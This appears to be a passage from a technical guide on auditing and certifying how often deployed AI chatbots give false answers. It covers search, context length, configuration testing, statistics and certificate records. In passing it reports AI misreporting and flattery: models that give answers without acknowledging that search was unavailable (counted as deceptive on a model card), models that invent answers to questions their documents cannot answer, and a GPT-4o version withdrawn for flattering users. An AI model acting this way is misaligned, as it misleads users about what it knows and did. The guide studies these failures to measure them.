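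Search can also make answers worse. In a preliminary experiment, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had four models estimate numbers in fields such as health and personality research, with up to five searches per question. Estimates made with search were better in only 39.8% of comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, seemed to improve, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study suggests that search disrupts models that already know a topic well. Each dataset had only 25 questions, so the results don't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to test a system on its own users' questions.

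### When the search finds nothing useful

If the search fails or misses the right page, the model should say so. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, and classified 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. The GPT-6 Astra card uses a simpler test, which counts final messages that do not acknowledge that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. An auditor who discards every run with a search error would leave these answers out of the falsehood rate, although users receive them.

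The amount of text a model is given also affects its falsehood rate. The RIKER test includes trick questions about facts missing from the documents. Roig repeated it with 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents in the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at once. The table shows each model's lowest fabrication rate across all the temperatures and hardware tested.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
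|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |

All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had falsehood rates above 10%. GLM 4.5, the best model at the shortest length, was not tested at 200,000 because it does not support that much text. An auditor cannot extrapolate from short documents to long ones. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 had the same rate at 32,000 tokens, but their rates differed by 59 percentage points at 200,000. GLM 4.7's rate fell at the middle length, then rose sharply at the longest.

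A model can answer questions about documents accurately and still invent answers when the information is missing. With the shortest documents, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trick questions.

These rates apply only to questions that the documents cannot answer, so their effect on a service depends on how common those questions are. Suppose the search misses the necessary page for 10% of questions. A model that fabricates answers to 7% of those questions adds 0.7 percentage points to the overall falsehood rate, compared with 7 points for a model that fabricates answers to 70% of them. Supplying more pages can make a miss less likely, but it also lengthens the context, which may make fabrication more likely when a miss does occur. Operators can find out which effect is larger only by testing the complete system.

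### Why the same question brings different documents

Search engines continually update their indexes and change their rankings, so a page that was the top result on Monday may be fifth on Thursday. They can also adapt results to the user's location, language and history, so an auditor who sends every request from one office with a new account measures what a new user in that place would see. The model also adds variation because it usually generates the search query with some randomness.

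Earlier events in a conversation can affect the result. According to the GPT-5 card, once ChatGPT had used a connector, which gives it access to private data such as email, OpenAI limited browsing to cached copies of web pages to stop private data from leaking. The same question could therefore return an older version of a page.

Rewording a question can change which documents a model retrieves. Ganesh and colleagues added a keyword search of Wikipedia to their experiment with reworded prompts, using two sets of questions based on Wikipedia. With retrieval, the models answered more questions correctly across all wordings. But many questions that had always produced the same error now produced different answers depending on the wording. Paraphrases of the questions with unstable answers were also much more likely to retrieve different documents. A keyword search depends on exact words, so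 systems that interpret the question before searching may be less sensitive to wording.

Retrieval can lower ρ₂, the correlation between answers to different wordings of one question, which makes additional wordings more informative. But Mustahsan and colleagues measured a high ρ for systems with web search, which shows that repeated answers to the same wording are still far from independent.

### How one bad page can corrupt many answers

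Retrieval can also correlate errors on questions that seem unrelated. Questions about a drug's dosage, side effects and price may all lead to the same page. If someone introduces errors on that page, several answers become false at once. The auditor cannot see this cluster in the list of questions, because it depends on what the search engine returns.

Suppose 2% of users' questions rely on one page, and the page has a 5% chance of being wrong at any given time. When it is wrong, the falsehood rate is 2 points higher. The rate therefore varies between dates with a standard deviation of 2 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.44 points, which is almost as large as the standard error of 0.46 points in the 5,000-answer example. Asking more questions on the same day would not reduce this variation between dates, because all the questions that rely on the page would be answered from the same version of it.

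When an auditor tests a model with web access on a single day, using independently drawn questions, the ordinary standard error is enough for a claim about the model's falsehood rate with the web as it was that day, just as it is for questions that happen to share a subject. If the claim also covers the following months, the interval must allow for changes to pages, which can't be estimated from one day's data.

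A log of the retrieved pages shows how much the falsehood rate depends on a few of them. If an audit of 500 questions finds 10 false answers and six of them rely on the same outdated page, correcting that page would lower the rate from 2% to 0.8%. A similar error on another popular page could instead raise the rate above 3%. The auditor should report how many answers, both true and false, depend on the most-used pages.

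### Live search, a frozen index or recorded results

An auditor can let the system search the live web, give it a search tool that covers a fixed copy of the web, or supply documents saved from an earlier run.

| Method | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | The result describes what users receive | Nobody can repeat the search exactly, and a change in the rate may come from the model or the web |
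| Frozen index | Others can repeat the test, and different models search the same pages | The real search engine's ranking, coverage and current pages |
| Recorded results | Every run starts from the same documents, which isolates how the model uses them | Errors in deciding to search, writing the query and finding pages |

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, is a good example of how to use a frozen index. Its search tool searches only a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026, never live pages. Each model attempts every task eight times with search and eight times without, with the same budget and almost identical prompts. In a follow-up, the prompts for some runs with search also included an instruction to research the problem before writing code. The prompts for the matching runs without search included an instruction to research it using the model's own knowledge and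 what was already in its environment. Without that control, an auditor could mistake the effect of the instruction for the effect of search.

Testing a model with a frozen search index requires control over the search tool, and an auditor of a public chatbot usually cannot replace the provider's search engine. The auditor could connect the same model to a frozen index through a developer interface, but that would test a different configuration, and its falsehood rate might not apply to the chatbot.

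Recorded results are similarly limited because they may not cover a new query the model writes. When they don't, the auditor has to give the model the saved documents directly, which removes three of the five steps at which a falsehood can enter. This helps the auditor find out why answers are wrong, but not estimate how often users receive false ones.

Whether the model uses a saved snapshot or live search, the answer key must match the date of the documents. An answer that is correct according to an October snapshot may be false by December. With live search, someone must check the key on the day of the run, and the questions should be unpublished so that the model cannot find the test's answers online. The key also has to be more accurate than most. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that itself has an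 estimated error rate of about 3%. With such a key, even a system that made no mistakes could fail a 3% threshold.

For a certificate about a public service, the main run should use live search, because the claim is about the live service. If the provider can also supply a frozen index, the auditor can estimate how much variation comes from retrieval. Suppose verdicts differ in 2.2% of pairs of live answers to the same question, but in 1.4% of pairs with the frozen index. The 0.8-point difference probably comes from changes in search results, if both sets of runs cover the same dates and the samples are large enough.

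During the live run, the auditor should save every query, every list of results and the full text of each page the model opened, because links can stop working. In the study of fabricated references, 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent did not work, but only 3.5% were fabricated. Most of the other broken links had once led to a real page, and a saved copy would have let a grader check whether that page supported the answer.

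## Designing an audit that covers several configurations

Many services run in several configurations at once. Users may switch web search on or off and choose a reasoning effort, and the operator may write different system prompts for its app and its business customers. A certificate that covers all of these requires tests of more than one configuration, but even five settings with two options each give 32 combinations.

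Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, counted 30,720 ways to build a system that answers from documents, with eight components and two to five options for each. Testing them all would have cost more than $600,000 in model fees, so they ran 167. An auditor can economise in a similar way:

1. List every setting that differs among users, with its options and how often people use each. Remove combinations that cannot occur.
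2. Screen the settings on a small set of prompts to find out which ones change the falsehood rate.
3. Cross the settings that matter, so that every option of one meets every option of the others. Keep the remaining settings at their most common values.
4. Run the full set of prompts in each configuration that the claim will cover.

Screening settings to find which ones matter is safer than guessing. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports that AI agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well but failed when someone merely reworded an instruction.

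At a falsehood rate of 2%, 100 random prompts would produce only about two false answers per configuration, too few for a comparison. The screening set should therefore use hard prompts, such as ones that other models often get wrong. Selecting prompts that this system got wrong in its usual configuration would bias the comparison. Hard prompts show which settings matter, but the auditor has to estimate the size of the effect in normal use from the main run. If the screening result for a setting is unclear, the auditor should keep that setting in the main run.

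### One setting at a time or in combination

The simplest plan starts from the usual configuration and changes one setting at a time. Suppose a service has these true falsehood rates:

| | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system prompt | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| System prompt that asks for brevity | 1.9% | 4.5% |

An auditor who starts from a configuration with a 1.5% error rate and changes one setting at a time finds that the brief prompt adds 0.4 points and switching search off adds 0.8. Summing these increases gives a forecast of 2.7% for the untested combination, which would pass a 3% limit. The true rate is 4.5%. The 1.8-point difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on the other. The brief prompt adds 0.4 points with search on and 2.2 with it off.

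A factorial design tests the settings in combination, so it would have included the fourth cell. In *Do Interactions Matter?*, Box (1989) describes how the bearing manufacturer SKF found that changing two features of a bearing together made it last five times as long. The industry had made such bearings for decades, and Box suspects that engineers had missed this because they changed one feature at a time.

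Levy and colleagues found a large interaction between retrieval components. Three changes that each improved the ranking of the retrieved documents should together have raised the ranking score by 47%, but a system with all three gained only 17% because the components partly duplicated each other. For faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved documents support the answer, the separate gains predicted an improvement of 28%, and the best complete system achieved 32%. These figures may be close partly by luck, since the 32% comes from the best of many systems. When Levy and colleagues crossed five ways of handling the query with four ways of checking the evidence, 10 of the 20 combinations differed from the sum of the separate effects by at least 2 points. Differences of that size are far too large to ignore near a 3% threshold.

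Factorial designs also estimate each effect more precisely from the same number of answers. Testing five settings one at a time takes six configurations, so each effect compares one sixth of the answers with another sixth. A full factorial compares the half of the answers with a setting on to the half with it off. If the answers are independent, this cuts the variance of the estimated effect to a third. The estimate is the setting's average effect across all combinations of the other settings.

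### Testing only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of how to train small language models, had five on/off choices and ran 16 of the 32 combinations, those with one, three or all five choices on. Each choice is on in eight of the 16, and any two are on together in four. The design can therefore separate the effects of all single choices and all pairs, provided that no three or more choices interact. It leaves out the combination with everything off. If that is a service's usual configuration, the auditor can run the other 16, which are equally balanced.

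| Design for five on/off settings | Configurations | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6 | Each setting's effect in the usual configuration |
| Quarter of the factorial | 8 | Each setting's average effect, if no settings interact |
| Half of the factorial | 16 | Effects of settings and pairs, if no three or more interact |
| Full factorial | 32 | All effects and interactions |

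Even smaller designs exist for screening. A NIST handbook describes one that covers up to 11 settings in 12 runs. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional prompt instructions in 21 runs. Each run activated one of the 455 possible sets of three instructions.

In such small designs, an interaction between two settings can look like the effect of a third. Suppose the auditor adds temperature to the two-by-two example but runs only four configurations. The auditor uses the high temperature with the standard prompt when search is on and with the brief prompt when search is off, and the low temperature in the other two configurations. Even if temperature has no effect, the two high-temperature configurations average 3.0% and the two low-temperature ones 2.1%. The auditor would attribute this 0.9-point difference to temperature, although it comes from the interaction between search and the system prompt.

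A design that estimates the effects of settings well may still measure each configuration poorly. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tested every combination of two prompt types, two reasoning modes and four temperatures on 39 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem in each configuration. A comparison of the reasoning modes can use all 624 answers, but each of the 16 configurations has only 39, so one more wrong answer raises its error rate by 2.6 percentage points. Certifying a specific configuration requires testing it on a full set of prompts, so the auditor should combine only the settings kept after the screening.

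### The same prompts in every configuration

If each configuration gets its own prompts, one of them may look worse only because its prompts were harder. Using the same prompts removes this source of error, because the auditor can compute the difference prompt by prompt. Let dᵢ be the share of false answers to prompt i in configuration B minus the share in configuration A, and d̄ the average over all n prompts. The paired, clustered standard error is Miller's formula for families, with these differences in place of the scores:

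SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over families (Σ within family (dᵢ − d̄))²]

Suppose an auditor runs 500 prompts once in each configuration and finds 10 false answers in A (2%) and 20 in B (4%). Eight prompts get false answers in both, two only in A and 12 only in B. If the prompts are unrelated, each one is its own family, and the sum under the root is 12 × 0.98² + 2 × 1.02² + 486 × 0.02², or 13.8. The standard error of the difference is √13.8 / 500, or 0.74 points.

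Now suppose the prompts form 100 families of five. Four families each contain three of the 12 prompts that fail only in B, and two other families each contain one of the two that fail only in A. The sum becomes 4 × 2.9² + 2 × 1.1² + 94 × 0.1² = 37.0, and the standard error rises to 1.22 points.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Different, unrelated prompts in A and B | 1.08 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
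| Same prompts, unrelated | 0.74 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Same prompts, in families of five | 1.22 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

Comparing results prompt by prompt is enough to show that B is worse if the prompts are unrelated, but the result is inconclusive if they belong to families of related prompts, because the extra failures come from only four families.

Using the same prompts for every configuration makes the estimated differences between configurations more precise, but not the estimate of each configuration's own rate, as in comparisons between models. The auditor should also run the configurations in random order over the same period, so that changes over time aren't mistaken for effects of the settings.

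### Three summaries and the claims they support

Suppose a service has three configurations and the auditor knows their falsehood rates exactly. Configuration A has a rate of 1.5% and produces 70% of the answers users receive. B has a rate of 4% and produces 20%, and C has a rate of 3% and produces 10%. The usage-weighted average is 0.7 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 4% + 0.1 × 3% = 2.15%.

| Summary | Result | Claim at a threshold of 3% |
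|---|---|---|
| Rate for each configuration | 1.5%, 4%, 3% | "In configuration A, fewer than 3% of answers are false" is true |
| Usage-weighted average | 2.15% | "Fewer than 3% of the answers users receive are false" is true |
| Worst case | 4% | "Fewer than 3% of answers are false in every configuration" is false |

The average suits a claim about the total number of falsehoods that a service spreads. It understates the rate for someone who always uses B, which is nearly twice the average. The average also depends on usage. If the operator made B the default and its share rose from 20% to 54% at A's expense, the average would reach 3% without any change in the three rates.

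*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. An auditor who has run every configuration can report both from the same results.

The average needs its own standard error. To estimate it, the auditor can compute a weighted share of false answers for each prompt, here 0.7 times the share in A plus 0.2 times the share in B plus 0.1 times the share in C, and apply the clustered formula to those weighted shares. Combining the standard errors of the three rates as if they were independent would usually give too small an estimate, because the configurations share prompts.

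Users of different configurations may also ask different questions. People who switch search on probably ask more about recent events, so a rate measured on a common set of prompts may differ from the rate they experience. If the prompts come from a log, the auditor can record the configuration each one was asked in. The auditor can then run every prompt in every configuration to compare them, but count each prompt only in its original configuration when calculating the average.

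### Testing every configuration or picking one

Certifying that all tested configurations have rates below 3% does not require the stricter standard of proof that statisticians usually apply when they run several tests. Luettgau and colleagues list this correction among the burdens of conventional methods.

To see why, suppose the claim is false, so at least one configuration has a true rate of 3% or more. The auditor can wrongly certify the service only if that configuration passes its own test. If passing requires the upper end of a 95% interval to be below 3%, this happens at most about 2.5% of the time. Requiring the other configurations to pass as well cannot raise that chance.

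Requiring every configuration to pass makes good systems fail more often. If each of four good configurations has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all four pass only 41% of the time. Using the same prompts for all four raises this figure somewhat, because they then tend to pass or fail together. For an 80% chance that all four pass, each would need about a 95% chance of passing, which takes roughly 60% more prompts per configuration.

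If only one configuration has to pass, testing more of them raises the chance of a wrongful pass. A company might test four configurations, each with a true rate of exactly 3%, and seek a certificate for any that passes. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975⁴, or 9.6%. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of configurations tested, which lowers it from 2.5% to 0.625% for each of the four and raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50. The auditor can instead choose a configuration using one set of prompts and test it once on a new set at the usual 2.5% level.

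A certificate that lists whichever configurations passed also needs a correction for multiple testing if readers are to trust the whole list. Each listed configuration is a separate claim, and each additional test is another chance for a bad configuration to wrongly pass.

### Configurations as a sample from a larger set

Some services have too many configurations to test every one. For example, thousands of businesses may build products on one model, each with its own system prompt. An auditor can instead test a few configurations chosen at random and use the results to estimate the average rate across all configurations.

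Suppose the configurations' true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With four configurations, the standard error of the average is at least 1/√4, or 0.5 points, however many answers the auditor collects. With so few clusters, the interval also needs the larger multiplier from the t distribution. The table assumes unlimited answers, an observed average of 2% and an observed standard deviation of 1 point.

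| Configurations drawn at random | Smallest possible standard error (points) | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.6% |
| 7 | 0.38 | 2.9% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.2% |

The service could not pass at 3% with fewer than seven configurations. Even with 100, the claim would cover only the average rate across configurations. If the rates followed a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, about 16% of the configurations would have rates above 3%.

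This floor does not apply if the certificate covers only the four configurations it names. Auditors face the same choice with prompts, where they can report results for a fixed list or for the population they were drawn from.

#### Splitting the noise into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles several such sources of variation at once. The first step is to estimate how much variance each source contributes. The second is to predict the standard error of any planned audit from those estimates. For C configurations, N prompts and K answers to each prompt in each configuration, a simple version is

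variance of the average = V₁/C + V₂/N + V₃/(CN) + V₄/(CNK)

V₁ is the variance between configurations and V₂ the variance between prompts. V₃ reflects prompts that fail in some configurations but not in others, and V₄ is the random variation between repeated answers. Adding prompts shrinks every term except the V₁ term. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks that a language model grades, calls adding questions "futile" against one such component. It ran every combination three times because a single run cannot separate V₃ from V₄.

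Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the largest source of variance in the average score differs from test to test. On a safety benchmark, the choice of language model to grade the answers accounted for 43.8% of this variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80%, and prompt wording for 2.7%.

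The MMLU figure excludes a fifth wording that did not ask for the answer as a letter, which led the software to cut off many responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for prompt wording to 70%. An estimate of the variance between configurations therefore depends heavily on which configurations the auditor includes.

Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on computer tasks, using data from 17 models and six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. The leaderboard's intervals accounted only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Once the intervals included variation between tasks and harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

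A pilot can show where to spend the budget. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that three prompt wordings and three graders would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a basic design. A full factorial with five wordings, three graders and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

The pilot still needs enough configurations to estimate how much results vary between them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that someone who uses a single wording of the grading instructions "inherits its variance", and that three wordings are too few to estimate this variance precisely. If the effects of wording are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

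The calculation also assumes random sampling. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample from a broader universe of common strategies, but researchers usually choose such strategies deliberately. An auditor can do better by drawing system prompts at random from the operator's records, giving heavily used prompts a higher chance of selection.

### Who chooses the configuration

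The developer usually knows which settings make a system look best. Using them is legitimate if the audit is meant to show what the system can do. The International Network uses the term capability elicitation for adjusting prompts and settings to bring out an ability that the defaults may hide. A falsehood rate measured with these settings can help an operator decide how to set up a service. To support a claim about the answers the public receives, the auditor should test the settings people actually use, even if better ones exist.

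Llama 4, a family of models from Meta, shows how selection can affect a public ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between pairs of answers. Messing, citing Singh and colleagues (2025), reports that 27 private variants were tested on Chatbot Arena before the launch and that only the top scorer's result became public.

The best-scoring of many variants looks better than it is, even if all of them are equally good. With K variants and measurement noise of standard deviation σ, the expected advantage is σ times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, or about 2.0σ for 27 variants. Messing estimates that this advantage was 45 rating points in a sample with about 163 votes per model, but only about 10 points at the number of votes that models typically had at launch. Collecting more data therefore removes much of the advantage.

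If a truthfulness audit covered 27 variants, each with a true rate of 3% and a standard error of 0.5 points, the lowest measured rate would average about 2.0%. The chance that at least one variant passes at 3% would be about one half if the results were independent.

The International Network recommends using separate sets of questions for tuning and for the final result, and recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. That split leaves too few final questions to measure a low falsehood rate well. With 1,000 questions, the final evaluation would use only 200 to 300, and a system with a 2% falsehood rate would answer about four to six of them falsely. An auditor who expects a low rate should therefore reserve most of the questions for the final evaluation.

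Using new prompts removes the advantage from luck, but this does not show whether a developer submitted a variant that really is more truthful than the public one. To check, the auditor can send some of the prompts through an ordinary user account and compare the verdict on each with the verdict for the submitted system.

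## What a certificate must specify and when it lapses

An audited falsehood rate applies only to the configuration that was tested. A certificate must therefore describe that configuration in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a service still uses it, and must include rules for what happens when the service changes. Otherwise, an operator could replace the model after the audit and keep displaying the certificate.

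### Why a product name is not enough

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. OpenAI described a fast model called gpt-5-main, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, and a router that chose between them based on factors such as the complexity of the conversation. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller "mini" models. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, such as users switching models, so the mix of models could change from week to week.

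The models behind the name behaved very differently. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported these results without web search:

| Model | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and presumably consists of questions the model declined. On questions like those tested, someone who switched from gpt-5-thinking to its mini version would have received fewer false answers, but also far fewer correct ones.

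A router can change a service's falsehood rate without any change to the models. Suppose the fast model gives false answers 4% of the time and the reasoning model 1.5%, whichever questions the router sends them. If each handles half of the questions, the service's rate is 2.75%. If the fast model's share rises above 60%, the rate exceeds 3%. An auditor who used OpenAI's developer interface would have missed this change, because developers could call gpt-5-thinking directly instead of going through the router.

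In August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two models at once. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a new version for ChatGPT, while the programming tool Codex and the product ChatGPT Work kept the July version. The new version also had a slider for reasoning effort. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort, which accounts for most use, and its capability tests at the highest.

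Smaller updates can matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026, PDF edition) gives scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts that could lead to disallowed content. On prompts about gore, the original version complied with OpenAI's policy 60.4% of the time, the May update 79.7% and the June update 82.7%. These scores measure policy compliance rather than falsehood, but a certificate issued to "GPT-5.5 Instant" would have covered all three versions.

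Providers also go back to old versions. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much and returned to the earlier one, whose system prompt it also changed. A certificate for the earlier version would apply again after such a rollback only if the rest of the configuration matched too, and in this case the system prompt did not.

### The record, field by field

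Each field in the record needs one of three labels. If the operator changes a fixed value, the certificate's rules on retesting apply. A permitted range lists the values the operator may switch between. "Not covered" means the certificate does not apply to answers produced in that state.

| Field | Why it belongs in the record |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | New weights can change any answer, and several snapshots can share a name |
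| Numerical precision, hardware and serving software | Rounding can change answers the model is unsure of, and software versions may explain why DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated more on some servers |
| Routing and fallback models | The mix of models determines the average rate |
| Decoding settings, output limit and reasoning effort | They change which answers the model gives and whether it finishes them |
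| System prompt | One added sentence can alter answers on every subject |
| Tools | Search can halve the rate, and other tools bring their own errors |
| Search provider and index date | The same query brings different pages from another provider or on another date |
| Memory | Notes from a user's earlier conversations become part of the prompt |
| Output filters | A filter can block or replace an answer after the model has written it |
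| Grader version and grading rules | Another grader would mark different answers as false |
| Source of the questions | The rate applies only to questions like those the auditor drew |
| Prompts, clusters and answers | Readers need all three numbers to check the interval |
| Dates of collection, grading and expiry | Models, web pages and facts change |

Auditors can easily overlook an assistant's memory because they usually work from new accounts. A regular user may have told the assistant something false months ago, and the assistant may now rely on it when answering. Unless the auditor tests accounts with realistic histories, the certificate should state that the audit did not cover memory.

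If a certificate covers the answers people receive, the auditor must test with output filters on and decide beforehand how to count blocked answers. Many safety tests omit these filters. OpenAI, for example, runs its tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards to examine the model itself.

A provider can withdraw the model that grades the answers before the certificate expires. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations describe this problem in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had used a language model to grade how other models recommend houses, and found that the test would break if that grader were withdrawn. It wants evaluators to plan for a replacement. If the auditor has saved all 5,000 answers, a new grader can mark them again. If it finds 110 false answers where the old one found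 100, then 0.2 percentage points of any later rise in the rate of false answers may come from the change of grader.

#### A completed specimen

The specimen below fills in the record for the 5,000-answer example. The service and its details are invented. Each of the 500 prompts is its own cluster because the auditor drew the prompts separately from a log of user questions.

| Field | Entry | Status |
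|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 3% of answers to English factual questions in the web app are false | Other languages and the phone app not covered |
| Model snapshot | example-large-2026-10-05 | Fixed |
| Precision, hardware, software | BF16, two GPU types, server software 4.2 | Fixed, but either GPU type may serve |
| Routing | One model; a smaller one takes over at the daily limit | Fixed; smaller model not covered |
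| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, limit of 8,000 tokens | Fixed |
| Reasoning effort | Medium, the default | Fixed; other levels not covered |
| System prompt | Version 31, full text held by the auditor | Permitted range: date and price list may change |
| Tools | Web search only | Fixed |
| Search | Named provider, live index, pages saved 2 to 15 November 2026 | Provider fixed; index may update while monthly checks pass |
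| Memory | Off, one new session per answer | Fixed; memory and longer conversations not covered |
| Output filter | On, version 7 | Fixed |
| Grader | Dated grading model, rules version 3, 400 verdicts checked by people | Fixed |
| Questions | Random draw from the web app's log for September 2026 | Fixed |
| Sample | 500 prompts, 500 clusters, 5,000 answers | Fixed |
| Result | 100 false answers (2.0%), ρ = 0.5, effective sample size 909 | Fixed |
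| Upper limit | 2.92%, one-sided 95% Wilson limit, chosen before the run | Fixed |
| Dates | Answers 2 to 15 November 2026; expires 15 May 2027 | Fixed |

The record has to name the method because the system would have failed with the two-sided limit of 3.13%.

An auditor without access to the servers cannot fill in every field of the certificate. The operator has to tell the auditor which numerical precision and serving software it uses. Every answer depends on these, so a certificate that marked them "not covered" would cover no answers. If the operator refuses, the certificate can cover only the period in which the auditor collected the answers.

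Some details should stay confidential. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested but withhold details that would undermine the test. A developer who knew the 500 prompts could train a model on them. The auditor can keep the prompts secret and publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor can do the same for a system prompt the operator does not want to reveal.

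### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

On 30 January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff and invites comments until 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. A guide completed in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft.

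According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, written by Princeton researchers, the draft's main demands are that evaluators document test settings, track results, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. It treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement.

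The draft's largest gap for certification is that it treats an evaluation as a single event and does not specify how often to repeat it or what should trigger a repeat. The Box Commons, a group that promotes credentials for AI agents, raises this objection in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) and also argues that certification needs fixed pass marks, independent evaluators and a record of who handled the evidence. The group has an interest in such schemes, but its objection is sound because the public needs a rule for when a test is out of date, even if a developer can decide this informally for an internal test.

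The International Network's guide gives a more concrete list. Evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, all settings and prompt templates, and whether safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs of the tested model and any grading model. The network warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or at reduced precision. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British announcement of the guide, calls it the network's first best-practice document.

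This list would fill most of the technical fields in the specimen. But the guide excludes the interpretation of results and tests of "propensity", meaning how likely a model is to behave a certain way. A falsehood rate in everyday use is closer to a propensity than to a capability. The guide also has no rules for expiry.

In the European Union, the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to developers of the most advanced models. The network notes that the chapter's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In an audit, this would mean showing that the false answers are real errors and not faults in the test, that the model would give them at a similar rate in actual use, and that someone else could repeat the work. The chapter concerns severe risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, so it sets no threshold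 for falsehoods and no conditions for a public certificate.

Voluntary reporting has not produced complete records. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes short standard summaries of evaluations, tried to write them for three popular models and had difficulty gathering consistent details. A certification scheme would have to make the certificate's fields compulsory.

### Two precedents for certifying products that change

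Certifiers of security products such as firewalls and smart cards faced the same problem decades ago. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying these products, a laboratory tests one version of a product in an "evaluated configuration", with particular options on and others off. The certificate does not cover the product if a customer installs it differently. A developer who changes the product submits an analysis of the change's impact. The certification body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major one requires a new evaluation.

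The weakness of this approach is that a product can lose its certificate when it is improved. A security patch creates a version that nobody has certified, so customers may have to choose between the certified product and the safer one. Similarly, if an operator would lose its truthfulness certificate by correcting an outdated price in its system prompt, it would have a reason to leave the error in place. The specimen avoids this by letting the price list change.

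The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-based medical devices apply for approval of future changes. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what result would be good enough, and what risks the changes bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan still needs one.

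A certificate could include a similar plan, which might let the operator reword its system prompt if the new version passes a retest with an agreed number of prompts. Under the FDA's system, manufacturers run the agreed tests themselves. For a truthfulness certificate, the auditor should run them, because an operator who holds the test prompts can try different wordings of the system prompt until one passes. A plan also cannot cover changes that nobody can describe beforehand, such as a new model trained on different data.

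### Checking that the deployed system is the audited one

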